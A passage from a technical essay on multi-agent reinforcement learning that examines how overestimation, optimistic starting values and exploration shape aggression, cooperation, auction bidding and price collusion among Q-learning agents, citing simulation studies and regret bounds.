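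The evidence on incentives is more direct for Gathering, a game in which agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Leibo and colleagues took networks that had learned to fire often and networks that had learned to fire rarely, played them against each other for whole episodes, and averaged the rewards. Most of the environments that posed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which the aggressive networks earned more against either kind of rival. The networks may still have overestimated their action values, but overestimation isn't needed to explain their aggression in those environments.

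Their other game, Wolfpack, rewards joint action. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward that grows with the number of wolves there. As expected, the wolves hunted together more when the radius or the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learning algorithm. In both games, agents with a higher discount factor defected more, and agents with a larger store of past experience defected less. Overestimation could explain both results, because a high discount factor amplifies maximization bias and more data should reduce it. Leibo and colleagues offer other explanations, namely that the benefit of removing a rival comes only later and that more experience helps agents dodge the beam or coordinate a hunt.

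Overestimation explains the effect of network size less well. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. If the cruder estimates of small networks caused defection, agents with small networks should have defected more in both games. Leibo and colleagues point out that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and that hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, so the agents with larger networks learned the harder behavior in each game.

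### Overvalued restraint in auctions

A high bid in an auction also fits the definition of an aggressive action, because it takes the item from the rival, and if both bidders raise their bids, both pay more. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, overestimates appear to make Q-learning agents less aggressive.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning agents bid a million times in first-price auctions for an item worth 1 to each. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In equilibrium, both should bid 0.95 and make almost no profit. But the winning bid averaged 0.24 over 1,000 simulations. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the agents did reach 0.95.

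Outdated value estimates can lead the agents back to a lower bid. Suppose both agents bid 0.3 for a while and share the wins, until one tries 0.4 and wins every time. The other tries different bids and eventually reaches 0.4 too. They now win equally often again but pay more. Each agent's estimate for 0.3 still comes largely from the time when both bid 0.3, so it is far too high against a rival that bids 0.4. This estimate leads both agents to return to 0.3, and once both are there, the bid is about as profitable as before.

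Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this by telling the agents after each auction the lowest bid that would have won, and letting them update the values of all bids at once. Because the restrained bid of 0.3 would have lost, the agents quickly corrected their overestimate of its value, which led them to converge on highly competitive bids.

In these simulations, every action value started higher than any bid could earn. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids and then varied the settings. Two of their versions used the same learning rate, discount factor and constant exploration rate but different starting values. Agents whose values started at 100 kept returning to low bids, while agents whose values started at 0 converged to the equilibrium. This comes close to a controlled test of whether inflated values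 affect competition, and here they reduced it. But the researchers inflated the values by raising all of them equally at the start, whereas maximization bias arises from taking a maximum.

The low bids also depended on the experimental conditions. Bichler and colleagues found higher bids with a lower discount factor, with more bidders, or when the two agents used different settings. Against Exp3, a learning algorithm that keeps a probability for each bid instead of an action value, a Q-learning agent eventually reached the equilibrium. Neither auction study reports comparing action values with the returns that followed.

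In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested frozen agents, whose learning had been switched off, in a simulated market where two Q-learning sellers set prices. The aggressive action in this market is undercutting the rival. Earlier work had concluded that the sellers keep prices high because each learns that undercutting brings retaliation. The test showed instead that high prices survived because the agents never tried to undercut, although doing so would have been profitable. This resembles what the hot stove effect would predict, though the cause may be different.

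### When overconfidence pays

In the chicken calculation, overestimation hurts both agents. But Johnson and Fowler (2009) showed in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* that it can also benefit the agent that overestimates. In their model of contests, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it and loses nothing. If both claim it, each loses c and the stronger one gets the resource. Each individual claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger, but it misjudges its rival's strength by a random error and adds a bias k to its own, where a positive k means overconfidence.

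Suppose r = 2, c = 1, and an individual has no idea whether it is stronger than its rival. If the rival also claims, claiming yields 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 on average, the same as holding back. If the rival holds back, claiming yields 2. Claiming is therefore never worse on average, and a bias toward claiming is advantageous. Overconfident individuals gain resources that stronger but cautious rivals leave unclaimed, and they don't give up contests they would win.

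Johnson and Fowler then let successful levels of bias spread through a population. When the error in judging a rival is a fixed amount, up or down with equal probability, the result depends on r/c:

- Above 3/2, the only stable population is overconfident, with a bias equal to the size of the error.
- Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable. An unbiased population can also be stable, but only if the errors are small enough.
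- Below 1/3, an underconfident population is stable, and for moderate errors so is a mixture of unbiased and very underconfident individuals.

With normally distributed errors, overconfidence is favored when r/c exceeds about 0.7, and underconfidence is favored below that. An unbiased population is stable only at the threshold. Larger errors in judging rivals favor a larger bias in either direction. If a conflict harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, the threshold falls to 0.45. The hawk-dove game is the special case in which k is infinite, so that hawks always claim and doves never do. Moderately overconfident individuals outcompete both hawks and doves.

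The model doesn't carry over directly to Q-learning. Its bias concerns an individual's own strength and persists because it brings higher payoffs, whereas maximization bias concerns the value of an action, arises from noise, and fades or persists whether or not it helps the agent. The comparison fits better when a developer trains many agents, lets them compete and keeps the winners, because that selection could preserve an overestimate that helps agents win. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), each Q-learning player adds a fixed bias in favor of some actions to its learned values and chooses the size of the bias in its own interest, given the other player's bias. A bias of zero gives ordinary Q-learning.

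### An experiment that would test the link

To show that overestimation causes conflict, an experiment would have to change only the value estimator and count attacks or clashes. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist. The nearest is *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (2025), which compares double Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning in a game where players can contribute to a common pot that is multiplied and shared out. When the players' reputations could change, double Q-learning led to markedly more cooperation, especially when the multiplier was low or medium. When reputations were fixed, the two methods differed little, and ordinary Q-learning sometimes led to slightly more cooperation.

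That result fits the guess by Tampuu and colleagues, but withholding a contribution is not an attack. Besides changing the bias, double Q-learning also makes each of its tables learn more slowly. The study used a learning rate of 0.8, at which a single reward nearly overwrites an estimate, so slower learning may itself have helped cooperation.

A better test could use Gathering, with two independent learners and several levels of apple scarcity. Every agent would have two value networks, to keep network size and the amount of computation the same. One group would use the ordinary maximum, another would choose actions with one network and value them with the other, and a third would use the lower of the two networks' values. Exploration, stored experience and the number of updates would be identical across the groups.

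At regular intervals, the researchers would freeze both agents and return to stored situations in which one could hit the other. They would make that agent fire, play out the rest of the episode many times, and subtract the average discounted reward from the network's estimate. They would then do the same for that agent's best peaceful move. The key measurement is the difference between the two errors. They would have to run this check both with and without the opponent's random moves to avoid the ambiguity in the Pong result.

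If overestimation causes aggression, agents should overestimate the value of firing more than that of collecting apples, and correcting the overestimation should reduce firing most where the two actions have nearly equal true values. If incentives cause the aggression, a better estimator should leave the firing rate about the same, or raise it where agents had undervalued firing. The clearest cases would be environments with so many apples that removing a rival gains nothing, because any firing there beyond the agents' random moves would be a mistake.

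The experiment should also pair agents with different estimators, because an error on one side can change the other side's behavior. Finally, the researchers could add a fixed bonus to the value of attacking in agents with otherwise accurate estimates. In a large population of agents randomly paired to play chicken, each point of bonus should raise the attack rate by about 1/7. If a bonus as large as the measured overestimate barely changed the attack rate, maximization bias could not be an important cause of the agents' conflicts.

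## Starting values, exploration and learning rates in repeated games

Inflated starting values can lead agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, much as such values kept bids low in the auctions that Bichler and colleagues simulated. This game is simple enough that one can calculate how high the starting values must be.

Designers often set initial action values higher than the actions can yield, a practice called optimistic initialization. Each action the agent tries then earns less than estimated, so its estimate falls and the agent switches to an action it has not yet tried. The high initial values are optimistic about the agent's own actions and are not a prediction that a partner will cooperate.

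### Strategies with one round of memory

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that play the game repeatedly and remember only the last round. In its main example, each agent gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.8 and the cooperator 1.8. Defecting against a cooperator therefore adds only 0.2, compared with 2 in the prisoner's dilemma used so far.

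A strategy specifies an action for each possible outcome of the last round. When both agents use the same strategy, only the first three in this table are equilibria. The fourth matters because learning agents can pass through it.

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After only one defected | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Yes |
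| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Yes |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | No |

An agent that follows win-stay lose-shift repeats its action after a high payoff (3.6 or 3.8) and switches after a low one (1.8 or 2). If one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. Under grim trigger, the agents keep defecting after one accidental defection until both happen to cooperate in the same round.

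Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium only if agents care enough about the future. An agent that defects gains 0.2 immediately but loses 1.6 in the next round, when both defect instead of cooperating. If the agents rarely explore, defecting is unprofitable when the discount factor γ is above 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the gain and the later loss are both 2, so γ would have to exceed 1, and win-stay lose-shift is never an equilibrium.

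### From mutual defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues first analyzed agents that never explore. Both use the same Q-table, and defecting has the higher starting value in every state, so they begin by always defecting. With γ = 0.6, mutual defection forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and mutual cooperation forever is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. The agents provably learn to cooperate if the starting values meet these conditions:

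- After mutual defection, the value of cooperating is between 5 and 6.5.
- After mutual cooperation, the value of cooperating is between 6.5 and 9.
- The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is higher than the value of defecting after mutual defection.

Suppose that after mutual defection, defecting starts at 7 and cooperating at 6, and that after mutual cooperation, defecting starts at 8.5 and cooperating at 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, learning goes through three stages:

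1. **Always defect.** Each round of mutual defection moves the value of defecting closer to 5. The value of cooperating stays at 6 because neither agent tries it. After 17 rounds, the value of defecting falls just below 6.
2. **Lose-shift.** Both agents now cooperate and get 3.6 each. But after mutual cooperation, defecting still has the higher value, so both defect in the next round. Alternating like this forever is worth (2 + 0.6 × 3.6)/(1 − 0.6²) = 6.5 to an agent about to defect, so the value of defecting moves from 8.5 toward 6.5. After two rounds of cooperation and two of defection, it falls below 8.
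3. **Win-stay lose-shift.** Cooperating now has the higher value after both mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The agents cooperate in every round from then on, and the value of doing so rises from 8 toward 9.

The starting value of 6 for cooperating after mutual defection is an overestimate only at first. Against an opponent that always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, so 6 is 1.2 too high. Once both agents follow win-stay lose-shift, the same action is worth 9, so 6 is 3 too low. The overestimate leads both agents to cooperate, which makes cooperation worth more than they had estimated.

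Pessimistic starting values have the opposite effect. If every value starts at 0, the first round of mutual defection makes defecting look better than cooperating, which the agents haven't tried. They then cooperate only when they explore.

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) compared the two kinds of starting values in simulations of paired Q-learning agents with one round of memory. Pessimistic starting values lowered cooperation across the whole range of payoffs and discount factors tested, but did not noticeably shift the boundary at which cooperative strategies began to appear. With either kind, cooperation required more favorable payoffs when agents explored more.

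Schaefer also compared the agents with people who had played the game in laboratory experiments. Cooperation rates for people and agents had a correlation above 0.8, and agents with optimistic starting values predicted human cooperation better than agents with pessimistic ones.

### Exploration, learning rate and shared tables

Exploration makes agents less reliable at learning to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues proved that agents that explore still reach win-stay lose-shift, or at least lose-shift, with high probability if the exploration rate and the learning rate α are small enough. The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/α, so a learning rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many rounds.

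A low learning rate helps because it reduces the effect of random moves on the values. In the example, a single update can change a value by at most 0.5 when α is 0.1, and by at most 0.05 when α is 0.01. At the lower rate, a few exploratory moves are unlikely to change which of two actions has the higher value.

The researchers also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of exploration and learning rates. Cooperation was more common when both rates were low. When agents took the lower-valued action 20 percent of the time, they never learned to cooperate, because win-stay lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium with that much exploration.

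Deep Q-networks also learned win-stay lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues first trained each network for 500 iterations against an opponent that moved at random, which taught it to defect. The network then played against itself while exploring less and less. In five runs, it reached this strategy at around iteration 6,000, though by a different path than tabular Q-learning.

The first stage may have left the networks with optimistic action values. Against a random opponent, which cooperates half the time, always defecting is worth 2.9/(1 − 0.6) = 7.25, and cooperating once and then defecting is worth 2.7 + 0.6 × 7.25 = 7.05. Both values are far above 5, the value of mutual defection. The researchers did not report the networks' action values, so this explanation is untested.

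These values also suggest that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. Starting defecting at 7.25 and cooperating at 7.05 in every state violates two of the conditions, but with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, the update rule still leads to win-stay lose-shift after nine rounds. In the table simulations that Bertrand and colleagues show, by contrast, agents failed to reach win-stay lose-shift when their starting values violated a condition.

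The proof's biggest limitation is that it assumes self-play, where both agents use the same table and therefore switch to cooperation in the same round. Two agents with separate tables would usually switch at different times, and the first to cooperate would get 1.8 instead of 3.6. Its estimate for cooperating might then fall before the other agent switched. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which separate learners kept changing strategies but mostly played win-stay lose-shift.

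### Cooperation without memory

Agents can cooperate even if they remember nothing about the last round. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated such agents in the same family of games. Each agent starts with 2 dollars and can put them into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and then split equally. Setting g = 1.8 gives the payoffs in the example above.

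Both agents started with values higher than any sequence of actions could earn. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, but in cycles:

1. While both cooperate, an agent that occasionally explores finds that defecting pays more, so its value for defecting rises.
2. Eventually one agent starts to defect regularly. The other's value for cooperating quickly falls, and it defects too.
3. Mutual defection lowers both agents' values for defecting. They rarely try cooperating in this phase, so its value still mostly reflects the time when both cooperated.
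4. The outdated value of cooperating is soon the higher one again, and both return to cooperation.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling because independent agents make correlated errors. Bidders in the first-price auctions described earlier returned to low bids in the same way, because their estimates were outdated.

To find out when these cycles last, they approximated learning as a continuous process in which both agents start with the same values. Lasting cooperation is possible only if the exploration rate ε is below

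1 − √( (2 − g)/g )

For g = 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, the limits are 18, 42 and 67 percent. These rates count all random moves, half of which are the preferred action, so a limit of 67 percent means taking the lower-valued action about 33 percent of the time. Even below the limit, some starting values lead to permanent defection.

As in the auctions, cooperation ends if agents can update the values of all their actions after each round. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that agents that learn about all their actions at the same speed learn the dominant action, which is to defect. Correcting an estimation error therefore makes agents less cooperative in this game.

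Slightly unfavorable starting values can prevent cooperation almost entirely. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, a version of *Learned Collusion*, Compte (2023) simulated agents without memory in a harsher prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 2.5 and a lone cooperator −0.5. Compte scaled the action values to an average payoff per round. The starting value was 1 for defection, its true value under mutual defection, and 0.95 for cooperation. The table shows how often agents escaped mutual defection within 10,000 rounds, and their average payoff.

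| Learning rate | Exploration rate | Runs that escaped | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 6% | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 86% | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 27% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 92% | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 1.07 |

To escape mutual defection, both agents have to try cooperating in the same round. With an exploration rate of 10 percent, this happens about once in 400 rounds. When only one agent tries it, its value for cooperating moves toward 0.925, and the other agent's value for defecting rises. Raising the value of cooperating from 0.925 to above 1 takes two joint attempts in quick succession with a learning rate of 0.5, and nine with a learning rate of 0.1.

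High learning and exploration rates also make cooperation fragile, which is why the average payoffs stay close to 1. In this game, an average payoff of 1.16 means the agents cooperated with each other in only about 16 percent of rounds. Bertrand and colleagues found that low rates favored cooperation, but their agents had optimistic starting values and did not have to escape mutual defection by chance.

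Compte then let agents add a fixed bonus to the value of cooperating whenever they chose an action, which works like a permanent overestimate. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 10 percent, two agents without a bonus each got a payoff of 1.16. If only one had a bonus of 0.04, it got 1.45 and the other got 1.56, so the overestimate raised an agent's payoff even when its partner did not share it. When the bonus was 0.08, the agent without it exploited the other and got 1.89, and the two cooperated with each other in only 19 percent of rounds.

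### When exploration never stops

Agents that keep exploring and learning at constant rates may never settle on one strategy. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore measured how much time agents with one round of memory spent on each strategy. They ran each combination of settings for 200 million rounds from ten sets of starting values, including very optimistic and very pessimistic ones.

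When the learning and exploration rates were both high enough, generally at least 0.1, the starting values had little effect in the long run. The time spent on each of the main strategies differed by less than 5 percentage points across the ten starts. With lower rates, the differences could persist to the end of the simulation. Optimistic starting values can therefore have a long-lasting effect on agents that learn slowly and rarely explore.

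After that, the agents abandon a strategy when errors in their estimates reverse the order of two actions, which is more likely when the true values are close. In the example with γ = 0.6, defecting against a constant defector is worth 0.2 more than cooperating. Under win-stay lose-shift, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 9 and defecting is worth 8.24, a gap of 0.76. Win-stay lose-shift should therefore be more stable than constant defection.

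Meylahn and Schäfer turned this comparison into a formula. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Win-stay lose-shift is more stable than always defecting if

γ > 2 × (T + P − R − S) / ( (1 − ε) × [ 2 × (R − P) − ε × (R + T − P − S) ] )

With the payoffs that Bertrand and colleagues used, the minimum γ for cooperation is 0.31 when 10 percent of moves are random, 0.40 at 20 percent, and 0.76 at 40 percent. Their agents had γ = 0.6, so cooperation should fail at the highest rate. It did fail in their simulations when agents took the lower-valued action 20 percent of the time, which is equivalent to making 40 percent of moves at random. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum is 1.5 even without exploration, so defection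 should dominate at every discount factor.

The formula is a rule of thumb because it ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations. To test it, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. They scored its predictions from 0 to 1, where always predicting the same outcome earns at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether agents would spend most of their time in mutual defection, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the boundary and on its cooperative side, agents often played rounds in which only one of them defected, and each was the defector about equally often. Grim trigger almost never appeared.

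Exploration can also help cooperation when the agents' actions change their environment. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analyzed a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation helps preserve a prosperous environment. Their actor-critic agents get a bonus, weighted by η, for keeping their behavior random. With two actions, the agents settle where the logarithm of the odds of defecting equals the value of defecting minus the value of cooperating, all divided by η. If defecting is worth 1 more and η is 0.5, the agent defects about 88 percent of the time, whereas without the bonus it would always defect.

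Random exploration weakens strong preferences for defection, which helps keep the environment prosperous. Cooperation then becomes more valuable, provided the agents give enough weight to future rewards. At intermediate levels of exploration, permanent defection is no longer stable, and cooperation can become the only stable outcome. Overestimation does not contribute to this result, because the analysis assumes that value estimates adjust much faster than behavior and are therefore accurate.

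### The dispute over learned price collusion

When the agents are sellers, their cooperation harms buyers. Banchio and Mantegazza give an example in which two sellers each charge 0.5 or 2, and buyers purchase a number of units equal to 3 minus the lower price. If both sellers raise their price from 0.5 to 2, their combined profit rises from 1.25 to 2. The buyers' surplus, which is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, falls from 3.125 to 0.5, a loss more than three times the sellers' gain.

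Researchers agree that Q-learning sellers can reach high prices in simulations, but disagree about why. In a widely cited 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers that remembered each other's last price and gradually stopped exploring. After prices had settled at a high level, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The other seller cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. They later distinguished high prices sustained by such punishment from those caused by optimistic starting values, which they called spurious.

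Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices to too little exploration. As Meylahn and Schäfer summarize their argument, agents whose exploration fades may settle on high prices before they have learned what the alternatives are worth, and the apparent punishment may be a by-product of learning. Meylahn and Schäfer found that cooperation can also last when exploration never fades, though they tested this only in the prisoner's dilemma, not in a market with many prices.

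The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supports the view that the agents have not tried enough alternatives. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, each with 15 possible prices. On average, prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They then froze the agents and repeated the forced price cut. As Calvano and colleagues had found, the rival responded, and in 92 percent of pairs the one-period cut did not pay.

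But an agent can do better against these rivals than by cutting its price for one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each seller, allowing for all its reactions. On average, switching to this plan would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent. Both sellers were already responding to each other as profitably as possible in only one of the 1,024 pairs. In five pairs trained until their behavior was stable, as in the original study, the average gain was still 10.4 percent.

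Other tests also cast doubt on the punishment explanation. Rivals lowered their prices after a forced price increase as well as after a cut. The return to high prices is weak evidence of punishment, because in 89 percent of pairs every combination of prices eventually led back to the same pattern. When the researchers paired each agent with a program that kept its price high until the agent undercut it and then competed forever, 77 percent of the agents undercut it within four periods. An agent that had learned to avoid punishment should not have undercut the program.

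As exploration faded, the sellers visited fewer combinations of prices, so many of their action values still reflected the starting values or a few early tries. The sellers probably underestimated the value of sustained undercutting, but the audit did not compare their action values with actual returns. But a lack of exploration does not always keep prices high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200 without adding training time, agents could test a smaller share of the combinations, yet prices fell to about a quarter of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

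The high prices also depended on which agents had trained together. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, prices fell to 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop in agents that kept learning, but further learning partly restored the high profits over tens of thousands of periods. Replacing one seller's agent might therefore lower prices, but perhaps only until the new pair learned to keep them high.

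## Deliberate optimism as a way to explore against opponents

Sellers that explore less over time can miss profitable prices because they have tried too few alternatives. Random exploration can help, but it is inefficient because it tests familiar actions as often as rarely tried ones. A more efficient method adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions the agent has less data on, and picks the action with the highest total. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty.

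### A bonus that shrinks with data

The best-known version computes an upper confidence bound for each action a:

U(a) = average payoff of a + √( 2 × log(1/δ) / N(a) )

N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and δ is the accepted risk that the true value lies above the bound. The formula assumes payoffs with a standard deviation of 1 and roughly normal noise. An untried action has an infinite bound, so the agent tries every action at least once. If δ is 0.01 and an action has averaged 0.2 over four tries, the bonus is √(2 × 4.61/4) = 1.52 and the bound is 1.72. The bonus falls to 0.76 after 16 tries and 0.30 after 100. Haupt and Narayanan used a bonus of the same form to offset the preference for safe actions.

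After four tries, this bonus is three times the maximization bias of 0.51 in the earlier four-action example. But the designer chooses the bonus and knows its size. The agent stores it separately from the average, so it can drop the bonus when exploration ends. Maximization bias is mixed into the estimates, and its size depends on the unknown true values. The designer also chooses optimistic starting values, but these are part of the estimates.

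The maximum of several upper bounds is still an upper bound. If every bound is at or above its action's true value, the highest bound is at or above the highest true value, as intended.

### Why optimism works for a lone learner

Suppose an agent takes an action because it has the highest upper bound. If the true value is near the bound, the action is a good one. If it is far below, the rewards will tend to fall short of the bound, the bonus will shrink, and another action will soon have the highest bound.

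Suppose no average is off by more than its bonus, and let Δ be the gap between the best action's value and a worse one's. The worse action's upper bound is at most its true value plus twice its bonus, while the best action's upper bound is at least its true value. The agent therefore takes the worse action only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, which allows about 8 × log(1/δ)/Δ² tries. With δ = 0.01, that is about 37 tries for a gap of 1 and 3,700 for a gap of 0.1. The agent's regret, its total shortfall compared with always taking the best action, is at most about 37 in the first case and 370 in the second.

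The proof assumes fixed payoff distributions, and the argument is useful only if the agent has enough rounds left to use what it learns. Suppose one action has averaged 0.5 over 100 tries and another has averaged 0 over four. Their upper bounds are 0.80 and 1.52, so the agent takes the second. That may be sensible with thousands of rounds left, but it is probably a mistake in the last round.

The agent must also be able to recover from a bad trial. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, note that an opponent may trap the agent in a bad state before the agent knows enough to avoid it. Regret then grows in proportion to time, whatever the learning method. They therefore assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded average time, whichever fixed strategy the opponent uses.

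Finally, the environment must not react to the trial. If an attack changes how the opponent behaves, its result reflects the value of attacking before that change.

### Upper and lower bounds in zero-sum games

In a Markov game, two agents act at the same time in each state, and their actions together determine the rewards and the next state. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, adapted optimism to zero-sum games of this kind. An episode lasts H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 that one player tries to maximize and the other to minimize. Their algorithm, VI-ULCB (value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds), controls both players:

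1. For every state and pair of actions, it stores an upper value, which starts at H, and a lower value, which starts at 0.
2. Before each episode, it works backward from the last step. It adds the estimated reward to the upper value expected in the next state, plus a bonus. For the lower value, it subtracts the bonus.
3. In each state, it finds a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the maximizing player goes by the upper values and the minimizing player by the lower ones.
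4. It plays one episode with these strategies and updates its estimates.

Step 3 is necessary because neither player can tell which of its actions has the best value without knowing what the other will do.

In a game with a single step, a pair of actions that the players have never tried has an upper value of 1 and a lower value of 0. Each player therefore values the untried pair as a complete win, and this deliberate optimism leads both players to try it. If the reward averages 0.5 and the bonus has shrunk to 0.1, the upper value falls to 0.6 and the lower value rises to 0.4.

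Bai and Jin measure regret by how much the players could have gained in each episode by replying perfectly to each other's strategies. They prove that, with high probability, the values of these perfect replies lie between the lower and upper values. The regret of an episode therefore can't exceed the gap between those two values, which shrinks as data accumulate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit on total regret after T steps grows in proportion to √T. Taking 100 times as many steps therefore raises the limit on total regret by a factor of 10 and reduces the limit on average regret to a tenth.

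This explains how self-play can prepare an agent for a worst-case opponent it has never met. The lower value of an untested way to exploit the maximizing player is low, so the minimizing player tries it. If it works, the maximizing player adjusts its strategy.

The bounds have to cover the best replies, not only the equilibrium value. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) developed an optimistic form of Q-learning that needs less data. The algorithm's bounds converge to the equilibrium value, but an opponent might still exploit the strategies it plays during training. They solved this by building the final strategy from a random mixture of earlier ones.

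No known method quickly finds the equilibrium in step 3 of VI-ULCB in every case, although existing methods usually do, and games with alternating turns avoid the problem. A more important limit for conflict is that the theorem covers only zero-sum games, so it doesn't show that two optimistic agents would learn to avoid clashes in chicken.

Self-play also requires control of both players. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes Maximin-UCB for opponents the agent doesn't control. The agent keeps an upper bound on the payoff for each pair of its own and its opponent's actions, then takes the action whose lowest bound is highest. It is optimistic about unknown payoffs but assumes the worst about the opponent's choice.

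Suppose the agent's first action pays 0 or 0.1, depending on the opponent, and its second pays −1 or 1. If the payoffs contain no noise, the bonus for the −1 outcome falls below 1 after that outcome has occurred 35 times in a game of 1,000 rounds. The second action's lowest bound is then negative, and the agent never takes it again because the first action guarantees at least 0. In a game of a million rounds, the bonus is slightly larger, and the agent receives −1 at most 64 times, whatever the opponent does.

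Ito and colleagues proved that the agent's regret, measured against the payoff a single fixed action can guarantee, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even if the opponent adapts. The result applies to repeated games with one state and requires the agent to see the opponent's actions. The benchmark is modest because it doesn't require the agent to take advantage of a weak opponent.

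### What an agent can't learn against an adversarial opponent

A more demanding benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, illustrate it with an opponent that plays rock in the first half of a series of rock-paper-scissors games and paper in the second. Over 1,000 games, a player choosing at random would win about as often as they lost. A player who always chose paper would win 500 and tie the rest.

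In Markov games, matching this benchmark can be impossible in practice. The table summarizes what Liu and colleagues proved for K episodes of H steps each. A simple policy depends only on the current state and step, while a general policy can also depend on anything earlier in the episode.

| What the agent sees | Benchmark | Opponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opponent's actions | Best simple policy | One fixed general policy | Can grow in proportion to K until K reaches about 2^H |
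| The opponent's full policy after each episode | Best simple policy | Any policies | Grows with √K |
| The opponent's full policy after each episode | Best general policy | A small set of policies | Grows with √K |
| The opponent's full policy after each episode | Best general policy | Up to 2^H simple policies | Can grow in proportion to K until K reaches about 2^H |

With 30 steps, 2^H is more than a billion episodes. The result in the first row holds even in a game with a handful of states and an opponent that never changes its policy. Seeing the opponent's full policy helps because the agent can calculate how every alternative would have done. The successful algorithms make this calculation optimistically, adding a bonus wherever the game's rules are not yet well estimated.

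Even with enough data, the calculation may take too long. Bai and colleagues proved that finding the best reply to a fixed opponent with a general policy is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem whose difficulty cryptographers rely on. The task there is to find which hidden subset of bits determines whether each answer is odd or even, when some answers are wrong. The proof uses a game with only two states and two actions per player.

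Therefore, if learning parity with noise is as hard as experts believe, no fast algorithm can guarantee low regret against adversarial opponents in Markov games. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different standard assumption, even for an agent that knows the game's rules and sees the opponent's policy after each episode. These are worst-case results about specially constructed opponents, so an agent may still learn to exploit many ordinary ones.

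### The cost of trying an attack

In the game of chicken, optimism favors attacking because a simple confidence bound scales the bonus with the range of an action's payoffs, which is 9 points for attacking and 2 for yielding. With δ = 0.01 and four tries of each action, the bonus is 6.83 for attacking and 1.52 for yielding. In the stag hunt, the same rule favors cooperating, because hunting stag has the wider range of payoffs.

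Suppose the opponent attacks in 20 percent of rounds and never changes. Attacking is then worth 2.2 and yielding 2.6. Even if the agent's averages were exactly right and it knew the exact value of yielding, it would attack 1,166 times before the bonus became too small to make up the difference. About 233 of those attacks would end in a clash.

The agent's regret would be 1,166 × 0.4, or about 466. But each attack lowers the opponent's average payoff from 3.2 to −0.2, so the opponent would lose about 3,960 in total. The standard regret measure leaves this out because it counts only the agent's own rewards. An algorithm can therefore score almost perfectly on this measure while harming others far more than itself.

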